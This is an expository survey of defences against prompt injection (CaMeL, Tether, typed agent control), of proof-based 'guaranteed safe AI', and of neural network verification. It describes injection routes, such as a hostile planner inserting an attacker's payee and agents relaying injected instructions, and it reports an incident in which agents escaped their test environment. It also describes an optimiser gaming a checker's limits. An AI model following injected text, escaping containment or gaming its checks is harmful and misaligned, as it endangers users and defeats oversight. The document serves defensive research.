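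An auditor of CaMeL has to read the interpreter, the policies and the code that assigns the first tags, but can ignore the quarantined reader. The auditor can't ignore the planner. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, for instance, treats a value that the planner writes directly into the program as trusted, so a hostile planner could write in an attacker's account number and the tag would not block the payment. CaMeL is therefore a defence against injected text. If the planner itself might be hostile, the auditor needs a rule that holds whatever program the planner writes, such as the signature rule.

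CaMeL has an excellent security record on AgentDojo, but it prevents the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an adapted run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. The agent completed 195 of 629 tasks under attack. Without an attack, it completed 29 of 97, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A rival has little reason to tune CaMeL well, and Nikolaou and colleagues got a better result by running it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 49 of the same 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both CaMeL and their extension of it, and a better planner would help with those. Another 17 are harder to fix because both systems' rules blocked the plan.

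CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to others. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Extensions of CaMeL

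Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can still be vulnerable when CaMeL protects each agent, because one agent may pass an attacker's text to another as an instruction. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. The rate fell to zero when they extended the interpreter to keep tags attached and forbid instructions that contain data from tools.

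*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner writes the whole program in advance, including loops and branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined vision model then reports what is on the screen.

CaMeL's own policies examine one tool call at a time as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states with arrows for the possible steps between them, and a standard tool called a model checker explores every path. A rule about payments could be written as

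```
AG(pay → approved)
```

where AG means "at every step of every path". If some path leads to a payment without approval, the checker returns that path and the planner tries again. The system has made no payments and sent no emails at that point, so there is nothing to undo.

This works for 22 of the 28 security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues took from CaMeL's AgentDojo tests. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a file. In a second test, on plans for responding to a security alert, the new check caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what the new check adds but gives little evidence of how often real plans go wrong.

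Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically what designs like this guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language. In its example, the recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" label after the quarantined reader extracts it, and the only possible labeling error is marking too much as untrusted.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asks what should count as a leak when an agent's job includes disclosing information. A calendar assistant, for example, is supposed to tell people when its user is free. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same rules but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is secure if it lets an attacker learn nothing that the reference agent wouldn't.

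Dongol proves that any fixed plan is secure in this sense if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call before the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that the timing of the model's disobedience doesn't depend on a secret or the software's responses. Moon and Varshney assume a stronger opponent, which can do anything the interface allows. Under Dongol's rule, an agent can't reply to an email after reading it unless an exception lets it use the tool for sending email.

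Human approval is one such exception, and Dongol shows that its effect depends on exactly what the user approves. Suppose a user approves a reply and the software then permits the next message, regardless of its content. An injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data. If the approval covers the exact wording, the attacker can't choose the message's content, though an attacker who can measure the timing may still learn whether the private data happened to equal the approved reply. For the same reason, the payment gate requires a signature on the exact payee and amount.

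### Agents that write and run code

CaMeL's planner must commit to a program before it sees any data, which is a serious handicap when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent keep writing new programs as it learns more. Each program must be in Haskell, a language whose types record what effects a program can have. A type checker rejects programs with forbidden effects before they run, and a library of labels restricts what the agent may do after it has read untrusted data.

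In their tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with security policies on. Every model they tried resisted all 105 standard attacks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't show which system was safer. The researchers therefore forced the part of the agent that read an injected instruction to obey it. Without policies, up to 42% of these forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 attacks failed for every model, but the agent completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 without policies.

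Many agents use an ordinary command line, the kind of interface that leaves containment verification with little to prove. A command such as `python report.py` doesn't reveal which files the script will read or where it will send them, and running it to find out could do the damage. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, handle this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system:

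1. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic.
2. It translates these records into a few kinds of action, such as reading a file, copying it or uploading it.
3. It checks the actions against a policy. If they pass, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. If not, it discards both.

Tether also labels files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy made the report confidential. When Tether can't determine whether data moved, it treats the data as having moved, so it sometimes blocks harmless commands.

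Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks. It stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. That scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, and runs that involve programs Tether can't trace, such as databases. However, Tether can block all contact with such programs.

The proofs behind the "verified policy engine" cover only part of Tether. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a proof tool, and proved general facts about it, such as that a denied action leaves the security labels unchanged. They did not prove that Tether translates operating-system records into the right actions, but tested this with generated inputs. The trusted computing base also includes the host's kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy, so an auditor can check the policy locally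 but has to trust a lot of other software.

### Whether able models will break the gate

All these systems face the objection that a sufficiently able model will find a flaw in whatever confines it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the software that enforced its limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows how badly engineers can implement containment, not that containment can't work.

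Moon and Varshney's theorem holds for a model of any ability, provided the theorem's assumptions are true. But a more able model is more likely to find a flaw that makes one of them false, such as an unguarded route to the internet that the engineers forgot. An auditor therefore needs stronger reasons to believe the assumptions when the model is more able. This favours a small trusted computing base backed by proofs, like seL4's, over Tether's larger one.

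Explicit rules also make flaws easier to repair. If someone discovers that `ping` can leak data, the developer can remove it from the list of permitted commands. As long as the enforcement works and nothing else changes, everything the old list blocked stays blocked. A developer who retrains a model to stop one kind of leak has to retest it for all the others.

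## The case for requiring a checkable proof with each output

The payment gate is simple because it only has to compare an amount with $1,000 and check a signature. Other outputs are harder to judge. If an agent writes a program and asks to install it on the company's server, a gate this simple can't determine whether some unusual input will make the program overwrite its own memory. Some researchers would require the AI system itself to supply a proof that each consequential output is safe, and a small checker would block any output whose proof failed.

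Requiring a checkable proof with each output extends proof-carrying code from programs to anything an AI system might produce, such as a drug dose or a plan for running a power grid. If it worked, an auditor wouldn't have to trust the model or anyone's tests of it.

### Why an untrusted system can supply the proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on the same fact as proof-carrying code: a proof is much easier to check than to find. They point out that 300 lines of Python are enough to check any proof in Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics. A superintelligent AI might write a proof that no human could follow, but it couldn't prove something false if the checker is correct and the axioms are true.

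Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Humans would control the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. Secure hardware would enforce the proof requirement. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, and AI chips would not run uncertified programs.

They expect the certified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which look too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and produced Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, though addition is far simpler than what a language model does.

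The paper claims that proof is the only way to make artificial general intelligence controllable. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. So if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe that a hostile AI may find.

Requiring a proof of safety is reasonable for a program on an idealised computer, because the axioms can say exactly what every step does. For a robot or a drug, the axioms are an incomplete description of the world. A safe system may have no proof because the description allows harm that could not actually happen. If the description is wrong, a dangerous system can also have a valid proof of safety.

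### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the approach a general form with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

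The world model allows rules about outcomes. A gate can refuse a dose above a set limit without a world model, but a rule against poisoning the patient requires a description of what the drug does in the body.

The certificate gives an upper bound, *p*, on the probability of violating the specification, according to the world model. When *p* is zero, the certificate proves that violations are impossible under that model. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what risk is acceptable, as it does for aircraft and nuclear plants.

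Each component gets a level based on how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 0 means that the component is missing or, for the verifier, that it gives no quantitative guarantee. The table gives some of the other levels.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
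| Specification (0 to 7) | Level 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Level 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Level 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Level 1: ad hoc testing | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | Level 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

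A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. Level 10 also requires that humans can read the proof, but Level 9 is enough for a formal proof because humans can read the checker instead. One system can also mix levels, with an exact model of its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

### A strong case: code that reads a file

Suppose an AI system writes a routine that reads the supplier's name from an invoice file. The first byte of the file gives the name's length, and the name follows. The routine has 64 places for the name, numbered 0 to 63.

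```
read_name(file, len):
    if len == 0: reject
    n = file[0]
    if n > 64 or n + 1 > len: reject
    for j = 0 to n - 1:
        name[j] = file[j + 1]
```

An attacker might send a 10-byte file labeled as containing a 60-byte name. Without the second check, the routine would copy whatever came after the file in memory, which might be another customer's data.

The specification requires every read to stay inside the file and every write to stay inside `name`. The proof starts with the first check, which makes it safe to read `file[0]`. Inside the loop, *j* is at most *n* − 1. The second check guarantees that *n* is at most 64, so *j* is at most 63 and the write is safe. It also guarantees that *n* is at most `len` − 1, so position *j* + 1 is inside the file and the read is safe.

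This approach combines a Level 3 specification with a Level 9 verifier. The proof covers every possible file, so nobody has to predict what attackers will send. The auditor still relies on descriptions of the programming language and the processor, but people designed both to follow exact rules. Claude's no-crash proofs for Anthropic and Theorem have the same advantages.

Memory safety is a modest property, because even a routine that rejected every file would have it. For AI systems that translate old programs into safer languages, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the more demanding requirement that the new program behave the same way as the old one. The old program then serves as most of the specification, though any mistakes in its behavior will carry over.

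### A weak case: a treatment plan

Dalrymple and colleagues also list a medical agent among their examples, with a model of the human body as part of its world model. Suppose such an agent proposes to give a patient a drug by continuous infusion. The drug is toxic above 20 mg per litre of blood and useless below 8. In a simple model, the level settles at

level = infusion rate ÷ clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. From a blood test, the hospital estimates that this patient's clearance is between 3 and 5 litres per hour.

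The agent proposes a dose of 50 mg per hour. The drug level settles at 16.7 if clearance is 3, and at 10 if clearance is 5. Both levels are within the limits, so the checker accepts the proof. Then the patient's kidneys get worse and clearance falls to 2. The level rises to 25, which poisons the patient even though the proof is still valid.

The hospital could try to prevent this by assuming a wider range, say 1 to 5 litres per hour. But then a safe rate is at most 20 mg per hour and an effective rate is at least 40, so no plan passes. More cautious assumptions in the world model can make a guarantee more reliable, but they can also rule out every useful output.

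For an output as simple as a dose, the checker could do the division itself, without a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop a related idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think engineers cannot feasibly understand an AI component as thoroughly as other critical parts, so they would surround it with simpler guards that block unacceptable behaviour. A guard on the infusion pump might refuse any rate above 60 mg per hour. It would need only a line or two of code, but the limit assumes a clearance of at least 3, so the guard would fail this patient in the same way.

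Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that many guards have to perceive their surroundings. To stop a self-driving car from hitting another vehicle, a guard has to locate that vehicle, and it may need another AI component to do so.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that problems like the patient's kidneys are the normal case. Proofs work on complete sets of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. Even with complete rules, it would be very hard to measure the initial conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong about an AI system in the real world. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

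In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compares the biology that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other AI safety work.

Defenders accept some of this criticism. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would estimate such facts from data and include the uncertainty in the world model. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

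They also give a simple formula for errors in the model itself. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% per hour, this lower bound is 99.4% for a six-hour infusion but only 49% for a 30-day one.

This is a good argument for short guarantees that have to be renewed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, monitoring whether the world model's predictions come true, and switching to a trustworthy backup when they don't. The hospital could test the patient's blood every six hours and lower the rate if the drug level was higher than predicted, which would probably detect the failing kidneys in time. This approach wouldn't help with harms that are sudden or irreversible. It also can't prove the value of ε, which has to come from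 experience.

Another reply is that an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models are too. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's own model of the world.

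Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it matters a lot to an auditor, but explicit assumptions aren't always the best evidence available. For example, a clinical trial can reveal a side effect that nobody had thought to include in a model.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older form of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that the next revision of physics might make a safety proof based on current physics irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this version better. Current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions, so our ignorance about quantum gravity is a much less pressing problem than our ignorance about kidneys.

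In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, on the grounds that both attackers and the AI systems available to write proofs will soon be much more powerful. For example, Omohundro wants makers of self-driving cars to supply machine-checkable certificates that cover everything from the chips to the social harm of someone hijacking many cars to block roads. Better provers would help with the chips, but it is harder to see how they would model the hijackers accurately.

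### What researchers have built

Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at first. The plan was for a "gatekeeper" to check AI systems' work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams had joined the programme's work on applications.

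ARIA then cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning, because general AI models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple also says that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it changed direction because AI was advancing faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

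Neither reason is that the physical modelling failed, but the programme has produced little evidence that such modelling works. According to ARIA's main web page on the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. As of December 2026, the page listed no finished physical system with a safety guarantee, though the programme runs until the end of 2027.

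Progress on software has been much faster. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs. The run took about 16 days, and a human did nothing except start it. A lemma counted as proved only after the proof tool Coq accepted its proof.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a project in which AI rewrote the compression library zlib in the language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof also applies only to the Lean version, and most computers run the original zlib.

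Some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require a handwritten world model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) estimates one from logs of past actions and their outcomes. A shield, which is software that restricts the agent's choices, sits between the agent and its tools. The main theorem gives, at a chosen confidence level, an upper bound on the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state. The bound holds for any agent behind the shield, so the developer can swap in a new AI model without recalculating anything. But the theorem assumes that a known set contains every state that could follow each action, so an outcome missing from that set could invalidate the result.

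### What the auditor has to read

In the infusion example, the auditor can ignore the AI model, its training and the proof. That leaves:

- the limits of 8 and 20 mg per litre, and the medical evidence for them
- the equation that predicts the drug level
- the range of 3 to 5 litres per hour, and whether it fits this patient
- the checker, and the software that keeps the pump off until the checker accepts a proof

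Only the last item needs a programmer, and the others need a pharmacologist. For the file-reading routine, the auditor needs a one-sentence specification and a description of the programming language. Unlike the estimate of one patient's clearance, that description is used by thousands of other programs, so many people have a reason to look for errors in it.

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is funding tools that help people audit these specifications and assumptions by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI can do much of this searching too. If the AI finds a problem, the auditor doesn't have to trust it, because a person can confirm the problem directly. Its failure to find one is weaker evidence.

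The specification and the world model must also remain reliable when an AI system is searching for outputs that pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which usually tracks harm well can stop doing so once a system optimises against it. An error could therefore matter often when an AI system chooses the dose, even if it rarely matters when doctors do. If the hospital asked for the strongest treatment that the checker would accept, the agent would propose exactly 60 mg per hour, which would poison a patient whose clearance was even slightly below 3.

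Dalrymple and colleagues argue that written assumptions let regulators and the public challenge a developer's claims. A regulator who doubts the estimate of this patient's clearance could insist on a range that starts at 2 litres per hour. The proof for 50 mg per hour would then fail, and the hospital would have to lower the rate to 40 mg per hour or produce better evidence about the patient's kidneys.

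## The case for proving claims about a trained network

The payment gate protects the company whatever the model does, but some claims are about a network itself. Suppose the company adds a small neural network that scores invoices for fraud, and the auditor wants to confirm that it never flags a normal invoice. No gate around the network can establish that. Some researchers therefore try to prove claims about trained networks directly.

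Proving claims about a trained network is possible in principle because the weights stop changing when training ends, so a precise claim about the outputs is either true or false. A proof can settle it even if nobody knows why the weights have the values they do.

### Checking every input in a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the standard form of the problem. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. A verifier then searches the region for an input that produces an unsafe output. If it proves that there is none, the claim holds for every input in the region, including those that nobody has tested.

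Suppose the fraud network takes a single number, *x*, for how far an invoice is from the supplier's usual amount. A value of −1 means the invoice is for nothing, 0 means the usual amount, and 1 means double. The network has two neurons:

```
a = max(0, x)      # positive if the invoice is unusually large
b = max(0, -x)     # positive if the invoice is unusually small
score = a + b
```

The company raises an alarm when the score is above 1.5. The claim is that no invoice between zero and double the usual amount sets off the alarm.

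The simplest method, bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so the score is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because 2 is above 1.5. The claim is true, but the separate ranges don't capture the fact that *a* and *b* can't both be large at once.

The verifier can recover this fact by branching, which means splitting the region and checking each piece:

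- If *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so the score is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so the score is again at most 1.

Both pieces pass, so the claim holds for the whole region.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* is never above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and *b* is never above the line (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the claim without branching. But a straight line bounds a bent function only loosely, and the looseness builds up over many layers, so verifiers still have to branch on larger networks.

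### Why some networks are hard to verify

Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons like these has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, far more than any computer could check one at a time.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid this problem in general, because deciding whether such a network has an unsafe input is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed unsafe input by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

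One of these puzzles, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*p* or *q* or not *r*". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that encode such puzzles. The encoding can work like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
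2. Each condition becomes a neuron. For the condition above, max(0, *r* − *p* − *q*) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. Two further neurons for each variable detect values strictly between 0 and 1.
4. An output counts as unsafe if no condition fails and no value is in between.

The network then has an unsafe input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

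This result is about the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Four tools solved even the competition's puzzle networks, all 100 of them, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools competed on 30 sets of questions in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The year before, seven tools competed on 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

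| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to settle | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whether two safety conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Whether the advice meets ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether tiny changes to an image can change its label | 123 of 200 |
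| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, sometimes for only a few pixels | 18 of 18 |

How hard it is to prove claims about a network depends on more than its size. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but questions about it were easier for α,β-CROWN to answer. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways that are harder to bound.

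The claims also differ in scope. The controllers have two to six inputs, so a verifier can cover every state they could be in. An image has thousands of inputs, and a proof about an image classifier covers only images almost identical to one particular photograph. Nobody has proved that a classifier recognises stop signs, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain one.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One competition network was trained to withstand changes of about 3% in the brightness of each pixel. It labelled 57% of its test images correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 90% of these images right. α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of the images would keep their correct label under such changes.

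### Whether to trust the verifier

An auditor who relies on a verifier also needs to know that the verifier is correct. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including α,β-CROWN, which returned one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, returned none, although an AI coding agent wrote it in two months. Vibecheck's record is encouraging, but the organisers could usually detect a false claim of safety only when another tool found a counterexample.

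On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always reported "safe" would have done about as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, which is a reason to be cautious about its result here.

Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because a small checker confirms each proof. Most neural network verifiers have no such checker. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but when a tool reports that none exists, the auditor has to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

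Rounding can also make a proof wrong about the deployed network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, and different computers may round differently. An output very close to the limit could stay within it in the proof but cross it on the company's server.

### Why language models are much harder

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that if a claim covers every sequence up to some length, a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs more structured sets of sequences, such as all those that fit a certain pattern.

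Most researchers instead let the numbers that a model assigns to each token vary slightly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and believe they are the first to verify a model of that size from end to end. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, they certified 41% of cases and needed about 45 minutes per input. Attacks on the same model failed in 91% of cases, so the claims probably held in many of the cases they could not certify.

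The regions were tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their changes to a token's numbers were typically 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original sentence may be the only real text in the region. Their results for whole models also use a sampled estimate of one error term plus a safety margin, which is weaker than a proof. Current models are far larger than GPT-2 medium, so this method is far from covering what a user might type into one.

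### How understanding a network shortens the proof

Knowing how a network works can make it unnecessary to test every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could test them all and compare the result with shorter proofs.

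They found that the networks solve the task in two steps. First, attention, which determines how much weight each input gets, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The network then copies what it attended to, so the largest number nearly always dominates.

The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of this knowledge:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
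|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into parts, and that order hardly matters | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how the individual parts work | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It checks sequences with at most three different numbers, assumes the worst possible order, and uses the results to bound the network's accuracy on all other sequences. The sub-cubic proof takes even less computation because it relies on the structure of the weights. For example, one simple pattern accounts for most of the attention calculation and is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest.

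With this method, a mistaken explanation of the network can't produce a false guarantee. Each proof combines a general argument that holds for any network of this design with a calculation on the particular network's weights. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the calculation gives a lower number. An auditor can check the argument once and rerun the calculation without trusting anyone's account of how the network works.

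However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. This may be acceptable if the inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the input will look for the errors.

### Why unexplained parts weaken the proof

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the researchers don't fully understand the network. Its weights contain small irregularities that don't seem to do anything useful, which Gross and colleagues call noise. A proof has to hold whatever effect the noise has, so the researchers must assume that it always does as much damage as possible.

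Suppose a network has 100 unexplained parts, and each moves the output up or down by 0.1. If the parts are unrelated, most of these movements cancel out, and the total is typically about 1. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, any proof about the output has to allow for a total of 10. With 10,000 such parts, the typical total is about 10, and the proof has to allow for 1,000.

Accumulated noise weakened the proofs even for the toy networks. Without one technique for handling the leftover terms, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy. Some other short proofs guaranteed less than 0.001%, although the networks were almost always right. A large language model has many more layers in which noise can accumulate.

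Gross and colleagues also had to design their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a recipe that could in principle automate this step. It starts with a crosscoder, a second network that researchers train to describe the first network's internal numbers at many layers. The crosscoder's description uses a shared list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The recipe turns this description into a proof by following the error from layer to layer:

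error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error from the layer

Here *K*, the layer's Lipschitz constant, is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature pushes a neuron up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. Together they produce max(0, 0) = 0, but a description that adds up their separate effects gives max(0, 1) + max(0, −1) = 1, so it is wrong by 1.

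The researchers measured these interactions and trained crosscoders to have fewer of them. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature originally supplied about 30% of the input to a typical neuron. They raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description, which made the individual layers easier to describe. The method gives meaningful bounds for some single layers, but the errors are still too large for a useful proof about a whole model.

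### Certifying a model block by block

A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which takes a list of numbers and passes an updated list to the next. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) proposes certifying the blocks separately and then combining the results. Each block has a surrogate, an explicit version that a small program can run. A certificate records how far the surrogate's output is from the original's.

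To combine the certificates, suppose that the first surrogate is wrong by at most ε₁. The second block receives slightly wrong numbers and may magnify the difference by up to its Lipschitz constant, *L*₂. The second surrogate also adds its own error, ε₂, so after two blocks the total error is at most *L*₂ε₁ + ε₂. Continuing in this way through *n* blocks gives

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ × *L*ᵢ₊₁ × *L*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *L*ₙ

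Each block's error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later blocks. Andric proved this theorem in Lean.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on those constants. Suppose a model has 22 blocks, as TinyLlama does, and each surrogate has an error of 0.01. If every constant is 1, the bound on the total error is 0.22. If every constant is 1.5, the bound is about 150, and the first block's error alone accounts for about 50 of that.

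Andric assumes that real blocks have constants of 1 or less, but can't prove it. This would be surprising, because a block adds its results to its input, so any difference between two inputs passes straight through. The constant can be 1 or less only if the added part never widens that difference.

The experiments also establish much less than the word "certified" suggests. Andric's surrogates copy the original weights, so they are as hard to understand as the original blocks. The only errors come from numerical differences between the program that runs the surrogates and the one that runs the original blocks. For GPT-2 small, the average error was about 0.0000002, which is unsurprising for two versions of the same calculation.

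The certificates also cover only the prompts that Andric traced, and one GPT-2 experiment used two prompts. The theorem needs an error limit that holds for every input, but another prompt could produce a larger error. Andric states this limitation and distinguishes the certificates from formal proofs.

An outsider can easily check each certificate, because it identifies the exact files it describes and a small program can recompute its measurements. This format could be valuable if someone had simpler surrogates and real proofs to put in it.

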